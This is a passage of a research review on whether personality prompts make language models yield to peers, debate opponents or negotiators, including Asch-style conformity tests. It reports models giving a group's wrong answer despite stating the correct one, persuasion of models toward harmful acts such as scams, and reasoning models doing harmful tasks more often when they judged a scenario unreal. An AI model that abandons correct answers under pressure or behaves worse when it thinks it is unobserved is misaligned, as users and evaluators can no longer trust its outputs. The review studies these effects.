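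Someone who knows which model is stronger can improve accuracy by letting it speak first, without using a personality prompt. This order gave 68.78% accuracy, slightly more than a disagreeable strong agent achieved when speaking last. Without knowing which model is stronger, one risks making the wrong agent stubborn, and low agreeableness in the weak agent reduced accuracy by 2.42 points. Xu and colleagues tested personality prompts only with the strong agent speaking last, so we don't know whether a disagreeable strong agent that spoke first would do better still.

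### Extraversion changed how much the agents said

Agents with the high-extraversion prompt generally wrote longer justifications than those with the low-extraversion prompt, but they didn't consistently win more disputes. The agreeableness prompts changed who won but had no consistent effect on the length of the justifications, so disagreeable agents didn't win simply by saying more.

Whichever side received an extraversion prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence, whether the prompt asked for high or low extraversion. Any personality prompt may slightly reduce an agent's influence, for example because the agent has to maintain a persona while answering the question. Xu and colleagues could have checked this with a prompt that set all five traits to neutral, but their baseline has no personality prompt.

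If personality prompts do have such a drawback, the gain of 3.76 points when the weak agents were agreeable may have nothing to do with agreeableness, since it is about the same as the gain when they had either extraversion prompt. The benefit of making the strong agent disagreeable would be larger than the measured 9.55 points, because that figure would already include the harm done by the prompt itself. Comparing the high prompt with the low one avoids this problem, since both contain the same template. The difference is 20.6 points for the strong agent and 8.6 for the weak agents.

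### The prompts and the simplified check

The agreeableness prompts instruct the agent on whether to change its answer. The high-agreeableness prompt tells it to "favour updating your answer toward compromise when disagreements persist", and the low one tells it to resist updating. The extraversion prompts only cover how the agent presents its reasoning and any change of answer, either assertively and decisively or cautiously and without much emphasis. The results follow the same division, so the contrast between the two traits could be due to the different kinds of instruction.

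Xu and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the experiment with the prompt that only names the trait. They tested one pairing, GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, on all four benchmarks. The effect was again in the expected direction. The strong agent won 82.71% of disputes when it was disagreeable and 78.56% when it was agreeable. It won 81.54% against agreeable weak agents and 78.13% against disagreeable ones.

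These differences are far smaller than those the full prompts produced in the same pairing. The gap between a disagreeable and an agreeable strong agent was about 17 points with the full prompts and about 4 with the bare ones. For the weak agents, the gap fell from about 23 points to about 3. The gain in accuracy also disappeared. The best result with a bare prompt was 74.17%, while the same pairing averaged about 74.4% with no personality prompt.

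Even the remaining differences are uncertain. The percentages for this pairing imply about 430 disputed questions in each condition, so a 4-point gap is fewer than 20 questions. Xu and colleagues give no significance test for this gap. They say the check "broadly reproduces the main directional pattern", which is fair, but the check also suggests that most of the effect depended on the sentence about updating.

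GPT-4o-mini is also a poor basis for generalising, because it responded to the full low-agreeableness prompt much more strongly than the other weak models did. The check can't distinguish the effect of a trait from the effect of an instruction, because a model told to have low agreeableness may simply treat this as a request to disagree.

### Bargaining and joint decisions

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) offers some evidence from prompts that gave no explicit instructions about giving way. The prompts described agreeable agents as kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting and empathetic, and disagreeable ones as critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious and hostile. Each agent dealt with a partner that had no personality prompt. In one task, the agent was a buyer who began by demanding a full refund from a seller who wanted a bad review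 removed. By the last turns, agreeable buyers had lowered their demand by more than 40% of the price, while disagreeable buyers' reductions stayed below 10% for most of the conversation.

In another task, two agents with opposite rankings had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a burning museum. Han and colleagues added up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's first ranking. An agent that adopted its partner's ranking would score 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12. Agreeable agents reached 6 or 7, and disagreeable ones stayed below 3. The measure counts any change, including one that brings the agent no closer to its partner, but most changes were probably concessions because the task rewarded agreement.

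The agreement rates are much weaker evidence. In the refund dispute, agreeable buyers reached a deal in 20% of conversations and disagreeable buyers in none. In the museum task, the rates were 90% and 70%. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so each difference may be only two conversations.

Agreeableness didn't stand out in the museum task either. Open agents agreed in 90% of conversations, compared with 50% for closed-minded ones. The rates were 80% for extraverts and 40% for introverts, and 90% for neurotic agents and 30% for calm ones. Only conscientiousness made less difference than agreeableness. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conversations, but they give no reason to single out agreeableness as the trait that brings agents together.

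Conceding also doesn't always lead to agreement. The agreeable buyers gave up two fifths of their refund and still usually failed to reach a deal, perhaps because the seller didn't give up enough in return.

It is unclear whether agreeable negotiators do well. Huang and Hadfi cite psychological evidence that agreeableness generally goes with good negotiation outcomes. In the disputes that *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) examines, more agreeable models scored lower, including GPT-4 as both buyer and seller. No Big Five trait was significantly associated with people's scores in such disputes.

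Yielding could raise an agent's score when the alternative is no deal, or lower it when the other side would have settled for less. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), which simulates job candidates negotiating salaries and start dates with an AI hiring manager, separately records whether the two reach a deal and how they divide a fixed number of points. An agent's score alone is an unreliable sign of how much it yielded, so a study of yielding should measure concessions directly.

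The effect may also depend on whether the other party is a person or a model. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares simulated negotiations with ones in which people took part. In the low-stakes simulations, agreeableness moderately reduced the points won. In the study with people, the AI's extraversion had stronger effects than its agreeableness. Debates between models may therefore poorly predict how an agreeable or disagreeable model fares against a person.

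Borchers and colleagues studied a joint decision that involved no bargaining. Two agents labelled 579 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring, using eight categories such as greeting and encouragement. If they disagreed, they discussed the excerpt, and if they still disagreed, a third agent decided. Each agent was either "bold" (assertive and extraverted), "empathetic" (agreeable and open) or neutral. In four of the six models, pairs with different personas were less likely to agree at once than pairs with the same persona. The effect was largest in a small Llama model, where mixing personas nearly halved the odds of immediate agreement. If matched pairs agreed at once on 80 of 100 excerpts, mixed pairs would do so on about 68.

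Mixed pairs disagreed more at the start because their different personas led them to label the same excerpt differently. This wasn't resistance to a partner, since the agents chose their first labels without seeing each other's. Mixed pairs weren't significantly more likely than matched pairs to end without agreement. The discussions rarely improved the labels. Of 432 comparisons with a single agent, 70 showed a reliable difference, and the single agent was more accurate in 65 of those.

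Borchers and colleagues compared matched pairs with mixed ones, so their results don't show whether the bold or the empathetic agent usually gave way. They also closely read 150 discussions from one model, choosing cases in which the agents had reached the correct label. The agents gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns, although they were told to give one each time. When an agent changes its label without giving a reason, we can't tell whether its partner persuaded it or it just went along.

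## The view that a trait prompt is an instruction in disguise

Many of the prompts that make a model yield more or less to social pressure also ask it to behave that way. If a prompt describes a character as "comfortable disagreeing with others" and the experimenter then counts disagreements, the model can produce the expected result just by following the prompt. If a psychologist asked a participant to contradict the group and he did, we wouldn't attribute this to his personality. On this view, experiments with trait prompts often measure whether the model follows an instruction, and calling the instruction "low agreeableness" doesn't help explain the result.

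Bose largely accepts this view. The persona sentences in the line experiment use some of the same words that describe the behaviour it measures, so Bose treats the results as effects of those two sentences rather than of agreeableness as a trait. The results of another of Bose's experiments also look more like obedience than temperament, because the agreeable persona granted a burdensome request every time and the sceptical one almost never did.

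The objection has three versions, and each needs a different remedy. First, the prompt may name the outcome, in which case the experimenter should describe the character without mentioning agreement or giving way. Second, the prompt may use hostile adjectives, so that the model reacts to the insults rather than the trait. If so, politer wording should remove the effect. Third, the prompt may conflict with the task, as when an "uncooperative" agent has to reach a deal. The experimenter then needs to know how the agent would behave if simply told to refuse.

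One prompt can have several of these faults. The adjective list that Keluskar and colleagues gave to members of a team is hostile and also tells them to be "very uncooperative". The low-agreeableness prompt that Xu and colleagues used in debates names the outcome but contains no insults.

### Prompts that name the outcome

Some character descriptions state outright what will persuade the character. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model try to talk another into something harmful, such as a financial scam, in conversations of up to 15 turns. GPT-4o played the target with one of five profiles. In the conflict-averse profile, fear of rejection "drives you to accommodate others' requests to keep the peace". The anxious one includes "You trust people who promise quick fixes or guaranteed outcomes", and the emotionally sensitive one lists guilt-tripping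 and fear-mongering as especially persuasive. The gullible target defers to anyone who sounds like an expert. The resilient target has "a multi-dimensional defense against persuasion".

The resilient target was the hardest to persuade, whichever model did the persuading. Another model rated each attempt's effectiveness from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o as the persuader, the ratings averaged 3.76 against the conflict-averse target and 2.76 against the resilient one. With a much smaller Qwen model, the averages were 2.57 and 2.33, perhaps because its arguments were too weak to move even a compliant target.

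Liu and colleagues conclude that resilience protects against unethical persuasion, but GPT-4o's prompt had already instructed it to resist. The profiles suit the study's main purpose, testing whether persuaders exploit known weaknesses, because that test requires targets with weaknesses. But the profiles can't show that conflict-averse characters are easier to persuade, because they already describe those characters that way.

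Some traits can't be described without implying the behaviour. The NEO PI-R includes compliance in agreeableness, so removing every hint of yielding from a prompt also removes part of the trait. The remaining question is whether the other parts, such as warmth and trust, also make a model more likely to yield.

### Hostile adjectives in three kinds of task

Keluskar and colleagues tested the adjective list on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, using tasks from MultiAgentBench, a set of tests for groups of agents. In the coding tasks, three agents planned a computer game and wrote it in a shared file. In the research tasks, five agents discussed a topic until they had an idea for a study. In the bargaining tasks, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a consumer product. The agents in a group all received the list for low agreeableness, all received the matching list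 for high agreeableness ("very kind" and so on), or all worked without a personality prompt.

To see how the agents talked to each other, Keluskar and colleagues had a small model sort each part of a message into one or more of their four categories. They then calculated the share of all labels that were not acknowledgments:

φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) / (questions + disagreements + suggestions + acknowledgments)

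If a team asks 10 questions and makes 5 disagreements, 35 suggestions and 50 acknowledgments, φ is (10 + 5 + 35)/100 = 0.5. A high φ means the agents keep exploring and rarely accept a teammate's contributions. A model from another company agreed with 94% of the disagreement labels and 90% of the acknowledgment labels, so the labelling seems reasonably sound.

In the coding tasks, the low-agreeableness list raised φ to between 0.93 and 0.95 in all four models. GPT-4o's φ rose from 0.44 to 0.93, as acknowledgments fell from 56% to 7% and disagreements rose from almost none to 45%. The increase in φ was more than 12 standard deviations, mainly because runs of GPT-4o with the same prompt barely differed. DeepSeek reached a similar φ by making many more suggestions but only a few more disagreements, so a high φ doesn't always mean that agents are resisting each other.

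A model also judged how many milestones each coding and research team reached. In research, GPT-4o's teams fell from 10.5 milestones to 3.5 with the low-agreeableness list, Grok-3's from 17.0 to 11.8, and DeepSeek's from 9.7 to 5.8, while Claude's stayed at about 10.5. In coding, only Grok-3's teams did significantly worse. Keluskar and colleagues argue that the results differ because a code file has to meet formal requirements however badly the team gets on, whereas a research idea depends on the discussion.

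The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that coding is protected is weaker than it looks. Coding teams using GPT-4o and DeepSeek also reached fewer milestones, by 13% and 18% respectively. The confidence interval for GPT-4o ranges from a small gain to a loss of about 1.5 standard deviations.

Rude messages don't seem to explain the damage to the research either. In coding, Claude called a teammate an "incompetent fool", and 43% of its message parts contained hostile language, compared with 12% without the prompt. GPT-4o used none. Yet Claude's research teams lost no milestones, while GPT-4o's lost two thirds of theirs.

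Milestones and φ are weak measures of yielding, because a team can fail even when no one refused to change their mind. The bargaining results measure yielding more directly, since a deal requires one side to accept the other's offer. The table shows the percentage of the 100 negotiations in each condition that ended in agreement. It omits Grok-3, which never reached a deal under any prompt.

| Model | No personality prompt | High-agreeableness adjectives | Low-agreeableness adjectives | Neutral paraphrase of low agreeableness |
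|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

Keluskar and colleagues give Claude's agreement rate without a prompt as 31% in one table and 40% in another, and don't explain the difference. They also give DeepSeek's coding milestones without a prompt as 10.7 in one table and 12.1 in another. These discrepancies make the exact size of the effects doubtful but don't change the direction of any result.

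Because both negotiators had the same prompt, we can't tell from the agreement rate which of them gave way. Two agreeable agents may reach a deal because one accepts a poor offer or because both move towards the middle.

### What remains without the insults

If the hostile words had caused the whole effect, agents given the neutral paraphrase, which drops the insults, should have behaved like agents given no personality prompt.

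Some of the effect disappeared. In coding, Grok-3's φ was 0.44, the same as without a prompt, and GPT-4o's was 0.52, compared with 0.93 for the hostile list. Neither model voiced any disagreement, whereas with the hostile list, disagreements had made up about half of their combined questions, disagreements and suggestions.

DeepSeek is an exception. Its φ was still 0.89, and disagreements made up 13% of its non-acknowledgments, compared with 11% with the hostile list and about 4% without a prompt. Keluskar and colleagues say that no model produced disagreements under the neutral prompt, which is true of GPT-4o and Grok-3 but not of DeepSeek. They give no figures for Claude in this comparison.

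GPT-4o and Grok-3 didn't disagree with anyone, even though the neutral prompt told them to be sceptical of consensus. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because it shows that naming an outcome doesn't guarantee it. Bose used nearly the same description and it eliminated conformity, but the models and the situation were different. Bose's scripted peers were plainly wrong, whereas teammates planning a computer game may have said nothing that a sceptic would object to.

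On the research tasks, changing from hostile to neutral wording recovered about three quarters of the milestones that GPT-4o's teams had lost, but only about a tenth of those lost by Grok-3's and DeepSeek's teams. Insults therefore explain most of GPT-4o's loss and very little of the other two models' losses. Claude's research teams reached 12.8 milestones with the neutral prompt, more than without one, while its coding teams reached 10.0, compared with 12.1 without it.

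The models were more alike in bargaining. The neutral paraphrase lowered agreement by 21 percentage points in GPT-4o, 21 in Claude and 11 in DeepSeek, more than half the drop that the hostile list caused in each. GPT-4o had voiced no disagreement when given this prompt in coding, yet the prompt cut the number of deals it closed by more than half. An agent's statements to its teammates are evidently a poor guide to whether it will accept an offer.

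Keluskar and colleagues attribute what remains after the rewording to a real effect of the trait that varies between models, but the experiment does not establish this. The paraphrase removes the hostility but still instructs the agent to distrust consensus and put efficiency before diplomacy. It therefore addresses the objection about insults but not the one about naming the outcome. An agent that values efficiency might also leave sooner when talks seem stalled. DeepSeek's and Claude's negotiations were slightly shorter with the neutral prompt, although GPT-4o's were slightly longer.

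Another comparison partly supports the view that the effect is specific to agreeableness. In the coding tasks, the researchers also tested adjectives for low conscientiousness and low openness. These lists include unflattering words such as "careless", but they did not produce the disagreement that the low-agreeableness list produced in three of the four models. The models were therefore not reacting to unflattering words in general, but they may have been reacting to hostile ones, which only the low-agreeableness list contains.

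The harm also depended on how many agents received the hostile list, and in what position. In a small pilot, Keluskar and colleagues gave the list to one agent, the challenger, in a team whose other members had no personality prompt. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones when the challenger came first and 4.2 when it came second. Keluskar and colleagues recommend using a disagreeable agent only as a critic who goes first. That was the least harmful position for GPT-4o and Grok-3 but not for DeepSeek, and no team whose challenger went first did better than the same model's team without one.

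### Refusing a deal and bargaining hard

Agreement may have fallen to 1% or less simply because the agents took the prompt to mean they shouldn't make a deal. The task is to reach one, but the prompt tells both agents to be uncooperative.

Keluskar and colleagues tested this view with a control prompt that told agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. If the hostile list worked as an order to refuse, agents given either prompt should have bargained in much the same way. The researchers compared the percentage of negotiations in which an agent moved away from its opening offer.

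With the hostile list, GPT-4o's agents moved in 90% of negotiations, close to the 95% without a prompt. They kept haggling but almost never closed a deal. With the order never to accept, they moved in only 63%. DeepSeek's agents differed in the other direction, moving in 47% of negotiations with the hostile list and 87% with the order, as did Grok-3's, at 56% and 70%. The two prompts thus led to the same near-total lack of deals through different behaviour, which counts against the idea that the hostile list simply makes agents refuse.

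Claude's results are harder to interpret. When ordered never to accept, it ended every negotiation on the first turn and so never moved, although the prompt told it to keep proposing. With the hostile list, its agents moved in 36% of negotiations, but the order is a weak control for that result because Claude didn't follow the prompt.

The test also rules out only one instruction, "never accept". A model could well read "very selfish" and "very uncooperative" as "bargain as hard as you can", and such an agent would keep making offers but rarely accept one. A better control would tell agents to concede as little as possible and hold out for an excellent price, without using any personality words. If those agents behaved like the disagreeable ones, it would show that a plain instruction can produce the same effect as the adjectives.

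It would also help to know how far the agents moved. An agent that drops its price by a dollar and one that halves it both count as having moved, so the 90% figure for GPT-4o may include many very small concessions.

### Are models already too agreeable for the prompt to matter?

Keluskar and colleagues argue that prompts for high agreeableness have little effect because developers already train models to be cooperative, which leaves little room for an increase. Prompts for low agreeableness work against that training and have large effects. They conclude that personality prompts are mainly a way to make models adversarial.

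This view is roughly right about how the agents talked. In coding, the high-agreeableness list changed φ by only 0.02 in GPT-4o and 0.01 in Grok-3. It lowered Claude's φ by 0.09, so Claude acknowledged its teammates more. DeepSeek's φ rose by 0.12, the wrong direction for an agreeable agent and more than the maximum of 0.09 that Keluskar and colleagues state. Models may also be highly sycophantic to begin with, since *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that taking on a persona often made them less so.

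But the claim fails for bargaining, where the models could have agreed much more often than they did. The high-agreeableness list raised GPT-4o's agreement rate by 34 points, almost exactly as much as the low list reduced it. Keluskar and colleagues treat this as the only significant effect of high agreeableness on outcomes, yet Claude's rate rose from 31% to 60%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Even from the other baseline of 40%, a rise of 20 points in samples of 100 is unlikely to be chance. Only DeepSeek fits the claim. Its rate rose 8 points with the high list and fell 18 with the low one.

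The debates contradict it too. A high-agreeableness prompt lowered the strong agent's influence by 11 points, slightly more than the low-agreeableness prompt raised it. The high-agreeableness prompt told the agent to move towards compromise, so the drop may show only that models can follow an instruction to give in. But the prompt that only named the trait gives no sign of a ceiling either. In the one pairing that Xu and colleagues tested, high agreeableness lowered the strong agent's influence by about 2 points compared with no personality prompt, and low agreeableness raised it by about the same amount, though both changes are small and uncertain.

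Training may well have made these models sound about as agreeable as they can, but they don't accept most offers or adopt most of their opponents' answers. A prompt can therefore still make them yield more or less often.

### When it matters whether the effect comes from a trait

Someone who builds multi-agent systems might reply that it doesn't matter whether a sentence works as a character description or as an order, as long as it makes a strong model keep its answer when it should.

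This reply is a good one for someone with one task and one known outcome, but it is also a reason to drop the personality altogether. Xu and colleagues never tested their sentence about updating on its own, and a plain instruction to hold out for strong counter-evidence might produce nearly all of the effect. Its effects would also be easier to predict than those of a list of adjectives, which can cut a research team's milestones by two thirds.

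The distinction matters when the agent meets a situation the prompt doesn't mention. An instruction about changing answers in a debate gives us no reason to expect any particular behavior when the same agent negotiates a price or hears a user insist on a false claim, whereas a trait should affect all three. A designer who relies on "low agreeableness" to make an agent resist social pressure in general is therefore assuming more than the debate experiments show.

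The question also matters to a company that wants a friendly assistant. If warmth itself makes a model yield, the company has to choose between warmth and honest answers, or find a way to counteract the effect. If the model yields only because the prompt has sentences about harmony and compromise, the company can remove those sentences and keep the warmth.

This view, if correct, is most damaging to research that uses personas to stand in for people. A correlation between agreeableness and conformity in human participants is a discovery because nobody told the agreeable ones to conform. If a trait prompt in effect tells the model to conform, a matching correlation among personas is not evidence about people, and its size mostly reflects how bluntly the researcher wrote the prompt.

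### How to separate the trait from the instruction

One way to test this view is to train the tendency into the model, so that there is no sentence to obey, and then give the model an instruction that pulls the other way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models in *More Than Just Style*. They trained one version of each model to prefer responses typical of Myers-Briggs "thinking", which stresses logic and consistency, and another to prefer responses typical of "feeling", which stresses personal values and other people.

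In one task, the model chose between machines whose payouts it had observed more or less often. The smallest Llama model chose the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time before it was trained toward the feeling type and 31.3% afterward. Prompting the trained model to behave like a thinking type raised its rate to 66.3%, while the untrained model reached 78.6% with the same prompt. Training therefore made a difference of about 12 points when both versions had the prompt, compared with 43 when neither did. The authors stress that trained tendencies persist, and this one did, but a short instruction removed most of it.

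Their results on accepting offers are more relevant to yielding. As sellers, the feeling versions walked away from low offers more often than the thinking versions, even though feeling is the Myers-Briggs preference closest to agreeableness. The feeling version of the smallest Llama model also accepted 18.8% of travel proposals, compared with 39.0% for the thinking version. Myers-Briggs types aren't Big Five traits and these models are small, but the results give some reason to doubt that concern for others makes models yield more readily when no prompt calls for it.

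Researchers can also add a persona to a model's internal activations while it runs, without putting it in the prompt. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made personas added this way can steer sycophancy about as well as adjustments designed for the purpose. But a persona may still specify the behavior being tested, even without a written instruction. A devil's advocate, for example, is by definition someone who argues against others.

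The easiest test needs only better prompts, which would combine a character description with an instruction and vary the two separately. The descriptions would show kindness or coldness without mentioning agreement, harmony, independence or persuasion. Ruth, the invented receptionist who can't bear a quarrel and lets her sister choose every holiday, would fail because both details are about giving way. A better description might be "You are Tom, who visits a neighbour in hospital every Sunday and remembers everyone's birthday." His cold counterpart might laugh when a colleague trips and never ask how anyone is. Each character would then receive an instruction to compromise, an instruction to hold out for strong evidence, or no instruction about changing answers.

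If trait prompts are only instructions in disguise, the kind Tom and the cold Tom should yield equally often when given the same instructions. If the trait itself matters, the kind Tom should yield more often, even without instructions and in tasks the prompt doesn't mention. Bose has planned a version of the line experiment with the personas reworded in terms of behaviour, but hasn't run it yet.

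## The view that models act out the psychology they have read

Removing every mention of agreement from a persona may not be enough, because a model has already learned how people expect agreeable characters to behave. Its training data includes textbooks and lecture notes that describe Asch's experiment and its result. It also includes novels, advice columns and personality quizzes in which kind people avoid arguments and go along with their friends. A model told that it is warm and cooperative, and then shown five people who all pick the wrong line, may pick that line too because characters like that usually go along with the group in the text it was trained on.

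On this view, the model has learned that agreeable people give way in conformity experiments, and it imitates them when given an agreeable persona. It should therefore go along with its peers mainly when it recognises the task as such an experiment. If it instead treated a sentence about valuing group harmony as a disguised instruction, it should go along with them on any task.

Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem, called contamination. The questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Bose cites work in which accuracy on well-known tests fell by 57% on average when the answer options were rewritten so that memorised wording no longer helped. In a psychology experiment, the model may have memorised how the participants behaved. Franzen and Mader could drop the few students who had recognised their experiment, but descriptions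 of Asch's work are probably in the training data of any large model.

### Named and blind prompts, textbook and invented tasks

Bose built PsyAgentBench, a collection of classic psychology experiments adapted for models, to find out how much of a model's behaviour depends on this knowledge. Each experiment separately varies how the prompt describes the task and which task the model gets. In the named condition, the prompt tells the model which experiment it is taking part in, such as a replication of Asch's. In the blind condition, the prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise, with no psychological vocabulary. The task is either the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure. For Asch, the textbook task is comparing lines, and the invented one is the symbol-matching task, whose made-up strings are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data.

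In every version, the five scripted peers give a wrong answer before the model answers. The model has the warm persona, the sceptical persona or no persona. Bose tested every combination of version and persona on three models, with 120 critical trials in each condition. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model gave the peers' wrong answer, for the conditions where the paper prints full results.

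| Model | Task | Blind, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented symbols | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented symbols | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented symbols | 0.0 | 39.2 | 85.8 |

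With a blind prompt and no persona, the models almost never followed their peers. Zero conforming answers in 120 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, far below the rate of about a third among human participants. Naming the experiment made no difference to the two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B went from never conforming on the line task to conforming on five trials out of six.

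The model seems to have judged the lines correctly. In the replies where it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's instead. In one, it explained that it was following the group's consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. A model's explanation isn't a reliable guide to what produced its answer, but this one is hard to attribute to simple confusion.

A model copying Asch's results from memory would have conformed on about a third of the trials, but this one conformed on 83%. That rate is closer to the summary most people remember, in which everyone gives in to the group.

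The model may also have conformed without any knowledge of Asch. The named prompt contains the word "conformity", which strongly hints at what the experimenter hopes to see, and Bose accepts that the name may work in this way. One proposed check is to give the experiment a false name, for example by telling the model during the line task that it is in a study of anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on whatever number one has just seen. If conformity vanished, the name was causing it, and if it remained, the model was probably recognising the task. Another check is to use a made-up name, such as "the Penhallow conformity experiment", which has the suggestive word but no published result. If gpt-oss-120B conformed just as often under that name, we would not need its memory of Asch to explain the effect.

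Third, the name may signal to the model that nothing is at stake. Bose cites studies in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they identified the prompt as unreal. A model told that it is in a replication may likewise treat the wrong answer as harmless, and its behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it does when a wrong answer matters.

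### What changes when the lines become symbols

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are the best evidence that a model can act out a familiar scene. With the experiment named and the agreeable persona in place, it conformed on 46.2% of line trials but only 3.8% of symbol trials. If the persona sentence or the word "conformity" had worked as a general instruction to go along with the group, it should have worked on symbols as well. The model yielded often only when it had the agreeable persona and faced the famous line task.

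When alone, the Llama models made errors up to 10% of the time on the symbol task. These errors are unlikely to explain the drop, because models generally conform more on harder tasks. Bose also corrected the rates for errors the models made alone, but says the correction is imperfect. Even if it had wrongly removed 10 percentage points, the rate on symbols would have been about 14%, less than a third of the rate on lines.

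With the agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7% on lines to 85.8% on symbols. It kept 89% of the effect, while Llama 3.3 70B kept 8%. Bose takes this as a sign of a more general mechanism than memory of one experiment. The model may have learned what conformity experiments are supposed to show and applied that to new material, or it may simply have done what the name and the persona suggested.

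The results without a persona favour the second explanation. Conformity fell from 83.3% on lines to 39.2% on symbols, so more than half of the effect of naming disappeared when the task was unfamiliar. Adding the agreeable sentence raised the rate by about 47 points on symbols but only 13 on lines, where the model had little room to conform more. Much of what looks like a general understanding of conformity experiments therefore depends on the persona, and its wording could be read as telling the model what to do.

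So the two larger models seem to have yielded for somewhat different reasons. Whether Llama 3.3 70B yielded seems to have depended more on having a suitable situation, while gpt-oss-120B seems to have been more inclined to follow instructions about how to behave.

This comparison rests on a single invented task. Symbol strings differ from lines in more than how well known they are, and another difference could explain why Llama 3.3 70B ignored its peers. Three or four invented tasks, including some about length or size, would be much stronger evidence.

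### How far to trust the study

PsyAgentBench is a preprint by one independent researcher. Bose ran all the models through one provider and tried only one randomness setting. The 120 trials in each condition come from 20 runs over a small set of items, so they are less informative than 120 separate questions, and the margins of error don't account for this. These limitations don't cast doubt on the difference between 0% and 83.3%, but they matter more for small differences, such as the agreeable persona's apparent effect on Llama 3.1 8B on symbols.

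Bose's summary claim that the sceptical sentence eliminated conformity in all three models is informative only for gpt-oss-120B. Without a persona, the Llama models conformed on fewer than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment, so there was almost no conformity to eliminate. gpt-oss-120B had one cue to conform, the name of the experiment, and one to resist, the character, and it followed the character. This result fits the view that models act out stories, since every account of Asch's experiment mentions people who did not conform, but it fits equally well with the view that the persona is an instruction.

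### The blind results that matter most

The most direct test of the acting view is whether an agreeable persona makes a model conform when the prompt doesn't mention an experiment. Bose ran those trials, but the paper reports blind conformity rates only for models without a persona. It also gives no separate rates for the sceptical persona. Readers should be able to calculate both from the paper's trial-by-trial data.

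If Llama 3.3 70B with the agreeable persona also conformed about 46% of the time on lines under a blind prompt, the name of the experiment would be irrelevant, and either the persona or the look of the task would be responsible. If the rate fell to zero, the conformity would have depended on the prompt naming the experiment. A rate in between would suggest that the model sometimes recognises Asch's experiment on its own.

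The paper does report blind results with personas for its other experiments, and in some of them the persona clearly mattered. In the strongest case, gpt-oss-120B always granted the burdensome request with the agreeable persona and almost never with the sceptical one. The request was part of a task about returning favours, in which a scripted peer first either does or doesn't do the model an unrequested favour. The personas had the same effect with named and blind prompts, and in textbook and invented versions of the task.

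The model therefore didn't need to recognise that it was in an experiment to behave as its persona suggested. That counts against the idea that personas work only by making a model recall a particular study. It is still consistent with a looser version of the acting view, in which the model draws on what it has read about warm and sceptical people in general. Granting a costly request is also closer to obedience than to conformity, so the result can't replace the missing figures.

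### A persona that leaves nothing to measure

The favour task was meant to measure how much receiving a favour increases people's willingness to help. Suppose 70% of people grant a request after a favour and 40% do so without one. The effect of the favour is then 30 percentage points. A psychologist who asks whether agreeableness moderates this effect wants to know whether it is larger for agreeable people than for disagreeable ones.

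The agreeable model complied every time, with or without a favour, and the sceptical model never did. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether favours influence either character, because the persona had already fixed the answer. Bose calls this persona dominance and left the experiment out of the main results because of it. Without a persona, the favour had no consistent effect. Compliance after a favour was 1.23 times as high as without one in the named textbook version, and 0.77 times as high in the blind invented one.

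The conformity results for gpt-oss-120B come close to the same problem. The model conforms on 96.7% of trials with one persona and stops conforming with the other, so the results can't show whether agreeable characters respond more to, say, a larger group or a more respected one. Milder personas would leave room for such effects to appear. A researcher could use the nine graded levels from Serapio-García and colleagues to look for one at which the model yields on about half of the trials.

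Bose's other experiments make it harder to argue that models act out whatever they have read. Framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, appeared in gpt-oss-120B only when the prompt named it, and the sceptical persona reversed it. Anchoring didn't depend on being named. The model ignored the anchor on facts it knew and more or less copied it on invented quantities. The sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because they have already paid for it, never appeared, although it is in the same textbooks as the others.

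### Studies that find conformity with no experiment named

Bose suspects that some of the conformity other researchers have found in models is a response to being told about the experiment. But three studies from 2026 report conformity in models whose prompts gave them no trait persona and didn't mention Asch. These studies differ from Bose's mainly in how hard or how open the questions were.

*LLMs Trust Their Own*, published in September, tested 12 downloadable models on nine tasks. Before each trial, the model answered the question alone, and the trial counted only if that answer was right. The model then got the question again in a fresh conversation where seven participants had already given the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer on 13.3% of these trials. When they had to explain their reasoning before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%.

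Conformity rates varied widely around the average. One small Llama model conformed on 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Models generally conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. The four largest models, each with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), conformed on more than 20% of trials in only two of their 36 model-task combinations.

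One of the nine tasks was a written version of Asch's line task, and its results seem to contradict Bose's directly. Five of the 12 models conformed on more than 32% of trials, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* doesn't list each model's rate, but exactly five of its models are that small, and one of them is Llama 3.1 8B. That model must therefore have conformed on more than 32% of line trials, though it never conformed in Bose's blind condition.

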